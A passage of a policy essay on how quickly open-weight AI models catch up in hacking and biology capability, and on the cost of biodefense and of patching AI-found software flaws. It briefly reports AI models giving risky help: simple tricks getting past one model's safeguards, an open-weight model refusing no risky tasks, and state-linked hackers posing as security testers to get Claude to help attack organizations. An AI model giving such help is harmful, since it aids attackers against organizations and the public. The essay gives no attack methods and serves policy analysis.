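General ability is a rough guide to what a model can do for an attacker, so several groups have measured hacking separately. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Lyptus Research, whose results The Decoder reported, ranked 291 tasks by how long they take a human. Epoch AI built a version of its index from cyber tests alone, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months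 behind on cyber* used it in October 2026.

| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Tasks ranked by length | Several | 5.7 |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the lag has shrunk by its measure. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. But a real intrusion is more like the long network attack, on which open-weight models trailed furthest.

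Results on the same simulated network show how uneven progress is. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten tries. On a separate test with 41 real browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing the attack is evidence of danger to small, poorly protected organizations but not to well-defended ones such as banks.

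The clearest case of a dangerous capability spreading began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely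 hindered its tests.

These abilities are cheap to use. The code that fixes a flaw in the Firefox browser is often public before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Removing attack material from training

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to attackers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, doubling its failure rate. The model still kept 83 percent of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

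Kimi K3 came out 99 days before K3.1 Pro. If hacking ability rose steadily between them, 9.5 points equals about 16 days of progress. Measuring by the odds of success instead of the percentage gives about 27 days, because it accounts for gains getting harder near the top of a test. One developer's result on one test doesn't establish how well removal works in general, but a delay of two to four weeks is small compared with a lag of several months.

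Hacking ability is probably hard to remove from a good programming model because it draws on skills the model has anyway, such as reading unfamiliar code and noticing mistakes in it. Removal may work better for dangers that depend on specialized facts. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering biological-threat material out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information included in a question, and a model that can search the web can find much of it.

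Moonshot couldn't slow other developers down. GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. An attacker will pick whichever model is most useful, so how fast offensive capability spreads depends on the least cautious developer able to compete.

### What trials have found in biology

The nonprofit SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the risky tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tests. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, so trials with people are more informative than tests of the model alone.

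The research group Active Site ran the most realistic published trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled a difficult piece of virology work. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have slightly reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial makes a large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but later models may help more.

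Novices gain much more from AI on biology tasks that need no lab work. In a study published in early 2026, Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. In a smaller Anthropic trial in 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 to write plans scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for people without it.

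Evidence about experts is older and more limited. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the experts' scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the larger gain for experts matters because a trained biologist can already do the laboratory steps that nearly everyone in the Active Site trial failed to complete. No published trial of similar size has tested whether current models help trained biologists in a laboratory, and a trial of novices can't show whether they do.

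### The lag as time to prepare

In a 2023 paper on computing efficiency, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave an economic reason to treat the lag before a capability spreads as useful time. Falling costs let more people reach any given capability, which they called the access effect, and also let the biggest spenders build something better, which they called the performance effect. The leaders therefore usually discover a dangerous capability before others get it. Governments can use the interval to learn what the capability does and protect people against it, provided the leaders look for dangers and report them.

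Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, named this interval an "adaptation buffer" in an April 2025 essay. She argued against trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands indefinitely, because as costs fall, that would require controls on more and more people and computers. She considered preparation more realistic and less authoritarian, though she thought limits on access could still help by allowing more time for it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed similar reasoning. Fasano and colleagues credit the release with helping defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

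Attackers don't have to wait out the lag, because they can misuse the leading models directly. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had pretended to be security testers to get Claude to help attack about 30 organizations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts, which no developer can do once a model is on the attacker's own machine. Misuse is therefore still possible during the lag, but it is harder and more visible.

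Another objection is that the lag may shrink until it is too short to use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That is doubtful, since a developer that learns partly by copying the leaders will find it harder to overtake them, and Mozilla supports open models. AISI found that the lag in cyber capability fell, while Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability rose slightly.

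Even if the lag before offensive capability spreads stays constant, defenders may find it harder to use that time to prepare. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. Defenders who have half a year must now prepare for a larger jump in AI's hacking ability.

If skills and materials limit attackers more than models do, society would have more time than the lag implies. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made this argument about cyberattacks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He had argued that an accidental open release of Mythos Preview would have been "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The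 Firefox attack, for instance, works only if the victim visits a website that the attacker controls. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October 2026, he largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. A month or two is also a short time to judge the harm, because victims often discover intrusions long after they happen.

This objection has better support in biology, because the Active Site trial tested the physical work directly and nearly everyone failed. But it applies mainly to novices. A government laboratory or a trained biologist already has the skills and can get the materials, so the extra time for them could be close to zero.

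## What adequate biodefense would cost and how long it takes to build

A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop, while open-weight models have been catching up with the leading closed ones within months. A government that waits for proof of a dangerous capability before paying for a vaccine will probably get the vaccine years too late. US health agencies estimated in July 2026 that civilian medical countermeasures need $53.5 billion over the next three years, more than two and a half times what they would receive if annual funding stayed at the level of the president's 2026 request. Masks and cleaner indoor air could protect people against many pathogens sooner, but the estimate includes little money for masks and none for buildings.

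### One vaccine, from contract to expiry

JYNNEOS, a smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, took 16 years to get from its first NIH development contract in 2003 to an FDA license in 2019, even though German doctors had already given the weakened virus it contains to more than 100,000 people in the 1970s. Project BioShield ordered 20 million doses in 2007 for about $500 million, and deliveries began in 2010 under emergency rules. ASPR's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) lists a freeze-dried version, which keeps longer, among the products licensed since 2024.

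When mpox, a related disease, reached the United States in May 2022, nearly all of those doses had expired, leaving about 2,400 usable ones in the stockpile. Bavarian Nordic had finished hundreds of thousands more in Denmark, but the FDA hadn't inspected the new line that filled the vials, so 786,000 doses weren't available until late July.

The table gives rough averages for vaccines in general. The success rates for human trials come from a 2019 study by Chi Heem Wong and colleagues, and the early costs from a 2018 study by Dimitrios Gouglas and colleagues.

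| Step | Usual time | Share that succeed | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | 2–5 years | About 1 in 6 | $31–68 million through early phase 2 |
| Phase 1 trial (safety) | 1–2 years | 77% | In the sum above |
| Phase 2 trial (immune response) | About 2 years | 58% | Partly in the sum above |
| Phase 3 trial (protection) | 2–4 years | 85%, including approval | Up to hundreds of millions |
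| FDA review | 8–12 months | In the rate above | A fee of over $4 million |
| New factory, partly in parallel | 4–7 years | – | $50–500 million |

The three trial rates multiply to 38 percent. Esther Pronker and colleagues estimated in 2013 that only 6 percent of vaccines that enter animal studies reach the market, so most failures happen before human trials. Gouglas and colleagues put the cost of getting one epidemic vaccine through early phase 2 at $31 million to $68 million without counting failures, and $319 million to $469 million with failures included. A 2020 study by Andrew Lo and colleagues found that about 7 percent of vaccine programs without a company sponsor won approval after entering human trials, far below the 38 percent implied by the table.

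### Which steps money can shorten

Money helps most with failure, because a government can pay for several candidates at once. If each candidate has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each vaccine entering trials has a 38 percent chance of success, five vaccines give a 91 percent chance of at least one success. Drugs against infections succeed only about 16 percent of the time, so 14 are needed for the same chance. The real odds are worse because candidates against the same virus often fail for the same reason.

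Phase 3 trials are harder to speed up, since they can't finish until enough volunteers catch the disease. Suppose half of *N* volunteers get a placebo, a share *r* of that half catch the disease each month, and the trial needs *E* cases. If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases are in the placebo group, and the trial takes about 2*E*/(*N* × *r*) months. A trial with 30,000 volunteers that needs 150 cases takes two months if 0.5 percent of the placebo group fall ill each month, but 20 months if 0.05 percent do. A bigger budget can shorten the trial by raising *N*, but that doesn't help if nobody is getting sick.

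Ethiopia confirmed an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on November 14, 2025. It asked the United States for an experimental vaccine a week later and began a trial on December 8, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). Years of BARDA funding made that speed possible. The trial vaccinated 527 people, but the outbreak ended after 14 confirmed cases, so the trial provided data on safety and immune response but did not show whether the vaccine protects people. For diseases like this, the FDA can accept evidence from animal studies that a vaccine protects. Developing a reliable animal model is ordinary laboratory work that a government can fund years before an outbreak, and NIH plans to do so for Nipah and Lassa viruses.

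Regulators can move quickly in an emergency. The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after its maker applied. But regulators still need enough scientists, and the July 2026 estimate keeps the FDA's share at $234 million a year while BARDA's rises nearly eightfold.

Vaccine factories take years to build even with funding. In January 2009 the health department awarded Novartis about $487 million for a flu vaccine plant in North Carolina, and the FDA licensed production there in 2014. ASPR reports that manufacturers could produce 660 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within six months of receiving the right virus strain, enough to give 330 million people two doses each. The United States can keep this capacity in reserve because factories already make flu vaccine every winter, and it has no comparable reserve for any other pandemic threat.

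Plants that make mRNA vaccines could reduce this problem because they can switch targets by changing only the RNA sequence, as War on the Rocks (2026) explained. The health department ended about $500 million of mRNA research funding in August 2025, which makes it harder to meet the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would help more against some pathogens than others, according to aghuff's *The Defender's Advantage*. One well-matched vaccine can end an emergency if the pathogen changes slowly, but viruses like influenza keep escaping the immunity it gives.

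A government can therefore pay in advance for a faster response by testing vaccines against related viruses and keeping factories in use. A fast vaccine platform cuts *T*, the lead time for a new pathogen in the condition *T* ≤ *h* + *L*, from years to months, but only after years of spending on the platform.

### The government's five-year estimate

In their July 2026 professional-judgment estimate, four health department agencies put the need for civilian countermeasures at $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. The total covers research, development, purchases and upkeep, but not military programs or most of the work of getting medicines to patients. The law requires a new edition every March, but the previous one had come out in March 2024. The agencies used actual funding for 2025 and the president's request for 2026, so their judgment of need mainly concerns 2027 to 2029.

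| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including BioShield and pandemic influenza | 2,148 | 1,783 | 13,735 | 8,514 | 10,964 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | 2,052 | 2,120 | 2,322 |
| NIH | 2,852 | 3,497 | 3,546 | 3,596 | 3,647 |
| CDC | 440 | 410 | 742 | 779 | 814 |
| FDA | 261 | 234 | 234 | 234 | 234 |
| Total | 6,681 | 6,674 | 20,309 | 15,243 | 17,981 |

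BARDA needs $13.7 billion in 2027 by this estimate, but ASPR lists about $1.7 billion for the same three lines in the president's request, or $1.8 billion with staff costs. John Knox, ASPR's interim head, signed both documents. They don't strictly contradict each other, because only the request was constrained by other priorities. Still, the president proposed to fund only about an eighth of what the government's own experts think is needed.

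Two items make up 70 percent of BARDA's 2027 estimate. Funding for pandemic influenza would rise from $300 million in 2026 to $4.8 billion, mostly for factories and better vaccines. Funding for countermeasures that work against many threats, such as drugs effective against whole families of viruses, would rise from $43 million to $4.9 billion. The estimate is therefore a plan to build capabilities the country lacks rather than the cost of maintaining existing ones.

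Over the five years, $22.5 billion goes to work on multiple threats and $15.7 billion to pandemic influenza. Another $4.5 billion goes to drug-resistant infections, $2.9 billion to Ebola and related viruses, $2.3 billion to smallpox and $1.4 billion to anthrax. About $3.5 billion goes to chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, which fall outside biodefense. Only $645 million goes specifically to coronaviruses, all of it for NIH research, although some of the multi-threat money would also help against them.

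BARDA would struggle to spend $13.7 billion so quickly. It had about 268 staff in 2026, or one for every $8 million of its budget. With the larger budget, each would have to oversee $51 million. The estimate allows for this by raising management costs from $218 million to $708 million, but experienced contracting officers are hard to hire within a year. Larger sums were spent on emergency vaccine work in 2020, with help from the Defense Department's contracting staff.

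The stockpile's share is easier to predict because it follows from products the government has already bought. Medicines expire, and once BioShield finishes buying a new product, the stockpile has to pay for replacements. The agencies expect replacements for 13 such products to cost $126 million in 2025 and $947 million in 2029. The 2029 cost is nearly all of the $1 billion that Congress gave the stockpile for 2026, so a budget of that size would leave almost nothing for warehouses or the rest of its $11.9 billion inventory. JYNNEOS alone would need $120 million a year from 2027. The agencies warn that without the money, some products could disappear from the market, and the government would lose what it spent developing them.

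The total is still below the cost of meeting every official stockpile target. The agencies reduced their figures for four products, including JYNNEOS and an anthrax vaccine, because the earlier figures exceeded what Congress funds and what factories can make.

### Is the gap really $33.5 billion?

The agencies estimated that they would need $33.5 billion more than they would receive if funding stayed flat. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* reports that they need $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029 and would receive $20 billion under flat funding. The entire gap falls in those three years, and BARDA accounts for 83 percent of it.

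The word "flat" is misleading, because the baseline is the president's request for 2026 and Congress provided more. BARDA's three lines received $2,208 million instead of the requested $1,783 million, and the stockpile received $1,000 million instead of the requested $750 million. The baseline is therefore $675 million a year too low, which overstates the gap by about $2.0 billion over three years.

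The NIH figures have an error in the other direction. From 2026 on, they include $1,695 million a year for pandemic preparedness, up from zero in 2025. An appendix describes this money as a professional judgment, yet the agencies also counted it in the flat baseline, as if NIH already had it. Removing it from the baseline would widen the gap by $5.1 billion. That probably overcorrects, because the rest of NIH's baseline assumes a 37 percent cut from 2025. If NIH's 2025 level of $2,852 million fairly represents its current funding, the gap grows by $1.9 billion, and the two errors nearly cancel out.

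So the $33.5 billion figure is about right, though partly by luck. It is also uncertain by several billion dollars, because NIH says its numbers overstate the relevant research now that NIAID has changed its priorities. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $33.5 billion on capital expenditure every 15 days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Other price tags

Other groups have put very different prices on preparedness, largely because they were pricing different things.

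| Plan | Total ($ billion) | Period | Per year ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' estimate, 2026 | 53.5 | 2027–2029 | 17.8 | US civilian countermeasures |
| Alliance for Biosecurity, 2026 | 4.4 | 2027 | 4.4 | BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile |
| Apollo Program for Biodefense, 2021 | 100 | Ten years | 10 | Research on 15 groups of technologies |
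| White House plan, 2021 | 65.3 | Seven to ten years | 6.5–9.3 | Vaccines, drugs, tests, monitoring and protective equipment |
| G20 panel, 2021 | 75 | Five years | 15 | Extra international funding, mainly for poorer countries and global supply |
| CEPI, 2021 | 3.5 | 2022–2026 | 0.7 | Vaccine research, including the 100 Days Mission |

The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, asked Congress for a little over a quarter of what the agencies say BARDA and the stockpile need in 2027. Countermeasure makers would gain from a larger sum, so the coalition probably limited its request to what it thinks Congress might grant. It had asked for the same four amounts a year earlier in its *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025).

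The White House plan called for designing, testing and approving a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a threat, and producing enough doses for the whole US population within 130 days. Vaccines accounted for $24.2 billion of the plan's cost. The plan overlaps heavily with the agencies' estimate, so adding the two would count many of the same factories and trials twice. The G20 panel's $15 billion a year could reasonably be added to the American figures, because it would pay for laboratories and surveillance in countries where outbreaks may begin.

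The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense put the cost of its Apollo Program at about $10 billion a year, roughly as much as all current US biodefense spending. The commission's July 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence*, made AI the program's sixteenth technology priority. It calls for AI systems that spot unusual disease patterns, tools to trace who made a pathogen, and secure facilities for testing biological AI models before release. The update gives no cost estimate for these. Computing would probably cost little compared with a vaccine trial, but collecting disease data from thousands of hospitals and farms might not.

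CEPI's budget shows only the cost of preparing for the 100 Days Mission. It pays for early research and trials, but governments would still have to buy the doses and factory capacity needed to carry the mission out.

### Why defense is expensive in biology

The asymmetries Moulange drew on come from a 2025 paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) also summarizes that paper. The table pairs each asymmetry with spending that could narrow the attacker's advantage or preserve the defender's, but the pairings are not RAND's.

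| Asymmetry | Favors | Spending that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: pathogens copy themselves, medicines don't | Attacker | Masks and clean air, which slow the spread |
| Cost: one vial against billions of doses | Attacker | Reusable equipment, and screening of DNA orders |
| Range: any of 1,500 pathogens, or a new one | Attacker | Measures that don't depend on the pathogen |
| Failure: attackers can try again | Attacker | Several layers of defense, and tools to identify attackers |
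| Access: more money, staff and open science | Defender | Early access to new AI models for defenders |

Speed matters most in a pandemic because infections grow exponentially. Infections that double every five days grow about a millionfold in 100 days, but only about a thousandfold if masks and ventilation slow the doubling to every ten days. A real epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, but this difference in growth is why measures that only slow a disease can save many lives before a vaccine is ready.

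Turner noted that attackers' cost advantage also lasts, because stockpiles and response teams cost money every year whether or not anyone attacks. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect AI to widen the gap, since laboratory help from AI may improve as fast as computing does while physical defenses will not. This is plausible for factories and masks but less convincing for detection, which relies heavily on computers.

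These asymmetries don't combine into one ratio that could set a budget. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that no single balance exists, because the costs depend on who is attacking whom and how. In biology, they also depend heavily on the pathogen. Anthrax rarely spreads between people and antibiotics work against it, so a city can limit the damage with drugs it already has. A new respiratory virus spreads from person to person and may have no treatment.

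Defense can also deter attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures that RAND proposed in August 2026, including protecting sensitive biological data and disrupting access to materials. RAND counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, much as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues do. Moulange favors tools that trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, because attackers gain nothing from them. Deterrence works only on attackers who care about failing or being caught, and it doesn't prevent accidents or natural outbreaks.

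### Protection that works against any pathogen

Most US countermeasure money follows a "one bug, one drug" approach that needs a new development program for each threat, according to rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*. Each program can take years and cost billions of dollars over its lifetime. Physical protection doesn't require guessing the pathogen in advance, at least for airborne diseases. The costs below are rough estimates based on typical prices.

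| Measure | One-time cost ($ billion) | Yearly cost ($ billion) | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable masks for 55 million essential workers | 2.2 | Storage and training | 1–3 years |
| Reusable masks for all 340 million residents | 13.6 | Storage and training | Several years |
| Air cleaners in all school classrooms | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1–2 years |
| Air cleaners in all commercial buildings | 65 | 16 | Many years |
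| Genetic sequencing in emergency departments | – | 0.4–0.8 | 2–4 years |
| DNA synthesis screening worldwide | – | Under 0.1 | Months, once the law requires it |

The mask figures assume $40 for a reusable rubber respirator with spare filters. These masks filter at least as well as disposable N95s and can last for years, so they suit a stockpile better than disposables, which expire. The main difficulty is getting them to power plants and grocery stores before workers start staying home. In early 2020 the health department thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s, but the stockpile had about 12 million unexpired ones. In 2025 ASPR closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment. Closing these and a third warehouse for ultra-cold products freed $48 million for 2026, enough to buy 1.2 million reusable masks.

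The classroom figure assumes two $300 air cleaners for each of 2.3 million classrooms, plus $150 a year for filters and electricity. Applying the same cost per square foot to the 97 billion square feet of US commercial buildings gives $65 billion, close to the agencies' entire five-year estimate. That is probably too high, because warehouses hold few people and many offices could just install better filters. The evidence on how well clean air works is encouraging but limited. In a study of Italian schools, COVID-19 infections were about 80 percent lower in the best-ventilated classrooms, but only 316 of more than 10,000 classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and those schools may have differed in other ways. Cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu every winter, which gives building owners a reason to pay part of the cost.

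Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so unlike ordinary tests for known pathogens, it can reveal a new one. Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues estimated in 2023 that sequencing samples from patients at 30 percent of US emergency departments would cost $400 million to $800 million a year. In their model, the network detected a virus similar to the one that causes COVID-19 after about 79 infections nationwide. Detection that early would provide weeks of warning, which would help only if officials acted on an alarm about a disease that had barely begun to spread. The July estimate includes some related work, such as more wastewater monitoring by the CDC, but doesn't give its cost separately.

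Screening is the cheapest measure because DNA manufacturers only need to check orders and customers. At least two nonprofit groups offer free software, so most of the cost is staff time spent investigating suspicious orders. If customers spend about $3 billion a year on synthetic DNA and screening adds 2 percent, it costs $60 million a year. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense noted that researchers showed in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous proteins from most commercial screening programs. Updated software then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening also misses customers who buy from a company that doesn't screen or make DNA on a machine in their own laboratory. A legal requirement to screen would do more than extra money to stop customers from turning to companies that don't, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and others called for one in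 an open letter in June 2026.

Masks for essential workers, air cleaners in classrooms, emergency department sequencing and DNA screening would together cost about $3.6 billion up front and roughly $1 billion a year, excluding storage and training. The first-year total is less than a quarter of the $20.3 billion that the agencies want for countermeasures in 2027. These measures would not replace vaccines, since people can't wear masks indefinitely and clean air doesn't prevent diseases spread by food or insects. But they would be ready sooner, so they are a better use of additional money if dangerous capabilities may spread within a few years.

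### Money or coordination

Some experts think poor coordination limits American biodefense more than lack of money does. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for preparedness in 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the country officially recorded more deaths than any other. The ranking was a poor test of whether agencies could work together under pressure.

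In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, Friedrichs recommends steps to reduce risk that he considers quick and affordable (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2026). One is a White House office with authority to integrate agencies' biodefense budgets. The office would also give Congress a single investment plan and review preparedness every year. It would cost almost nothing compared with a vaccine factory, but its value would depend on whether agencies and congressional committees gave up some control over their budgets, which they rarely do willingly.

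Several failures support the coordination argument. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026). After the 2001 anthrax attacks, agencies built high-security laboratories without a government-wide strategy. *When Defense Multiplies Risk* (Lingenfelter, 2026), citing the Government Accountability Office, says nobody had compared the total number of laboratories with the country's needs. More money made that problem worse, because each additional laboratory handling dangerous pathogens is another place where an accident can happen.

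Legal restrictions also limit which threats existing money can address. BARDA can spend BioShield funds only on threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally identified, and rebuilding.tech argues that the department has been slow to add new ones. BARDA says its current funding doesn't let it buy products for other emerging diseases, so once NIH finished its work on a promising Nipah vaccine, there might be no agency able to pay for the next step. Changing the rule would help, but BARDA would then have to pay for more products from the same budget.

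Lack of money is clearly the main constraint on large trials, factories and replacing expired medicines. A White House office could decide which smallpox vaccine to replace first, but a $947 million replacement bill would still use nearly all of a $1 billion budget. Coordination matters more for detection, screening and distribution, where many agencies each control a small part of the work. For example, 786,000 JYNNEOS doses were held up in Denmark by the need for an inspection rather than a lack of funding.

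Prashant Yadav, a supply chain expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that scattered responsibility keeps the government from setting clear priorities. That would matter most if Congress provided only part of the $53.5 billion, which seems likely. The agencies list what they would do with the full amount but don't rank the items, so Congress can't tell from the estimate whether the next billion dollars should go to flu factories, broad-spectrum drugs or replacing expired vaccines.

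## What adequate cyber defense would cost and how long it takes to deploy

AI has made it cheap to find flaws in software but has done much less to speed up repairs. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse), and Anthropic knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. Repairing the weakest American systems would probably cost the government $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion a year. That is at most about as much as CISA's 2026 budget and far less than the $17.8 billion a year that health agencies want for medical countermeasures. Some of the work would still take about a decade because skilled staff are scarce and thousands of owners would each have to do some of it.

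### From a flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw stops being dangerous only after someone finds it, confirms it, writes a fix, tests the fix and installs it on every affected machine. The costs marked as assumed below are rough estimates based on typical pay.

| Step | Usual time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Hours to days | Under $1,000 per finding in one large scan |
| Confirming | Hours to a month | $1,500 for an expert's day (assumed) |
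| Writing a fix | Two weeks, for serious flaws already fixed | $5,000 for a developer's week (assumed) |
| Testing | Days to weeks | Small, unless a bad update gets through |
| Installing | 55 days for half of cases, over a year for the slowest | 33,000 staff hours for one flaw in one federal department |

The scan in the first row covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the scan cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. About 50 organizations have used the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, on their own software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

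Confirming a finding takes a person who can reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. According to Anthropic's dashboard of open-source findings (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and judged 94 percent of those valid. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the remaining 28,000 or so, and reviewing them at one expert day each would cost about $43 million.

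The 94 percent figure is generous because it includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider security problems. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but curl's verdicts are public. Each rejected report takes time that a maintainer could have used for a fix. Public agencies are also behind on assessing flaws. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* reports that NIST has marked about 29,000 flaws in its national database as "Not Scheduled" for analysis.

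Maintainers have fixed about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported to them. In May 2026 the share was 14 percent, but that figure covered only the most serious flaws. Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only patched flaws, so it is weak evidence of how long the other 86 percent will take. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time.

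Outsiders trust these numbers less than Anthropic does. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It counted only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings over the same period. The dashboard probably counts fixes that the ledger doesn't yet show. By either count, maintainers have fixed less than 2 percent of the candidates.

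Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. Customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in the full year covered by the dashboard. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, has assigned its own staff to open-source repairs and had completed 400 by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). So open-source fixes are slow mostly because there are too few paid maintainers, rather than because the fixes are difficult. At $5,000 each, fixing every valid flaw among Anthropic's candidates would cost about $180 million.

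After a vendor releases a patch, system owners have to install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the known exploited flaws in their systems, and that 8 percent remained unfixed after a year. The number of patches has since grown. In November 2026, Atlassian fixed 318 vulnerabilities in its workplace software and Google fixed 204 in the Chrome browser, according to CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*. Chrome mostly updates itself, but a company that runs Atlassian's products on its own servers has to schedule the updates.

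### Testing and the November outages

Organizations can deploy fixes faster by testing them less, but a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

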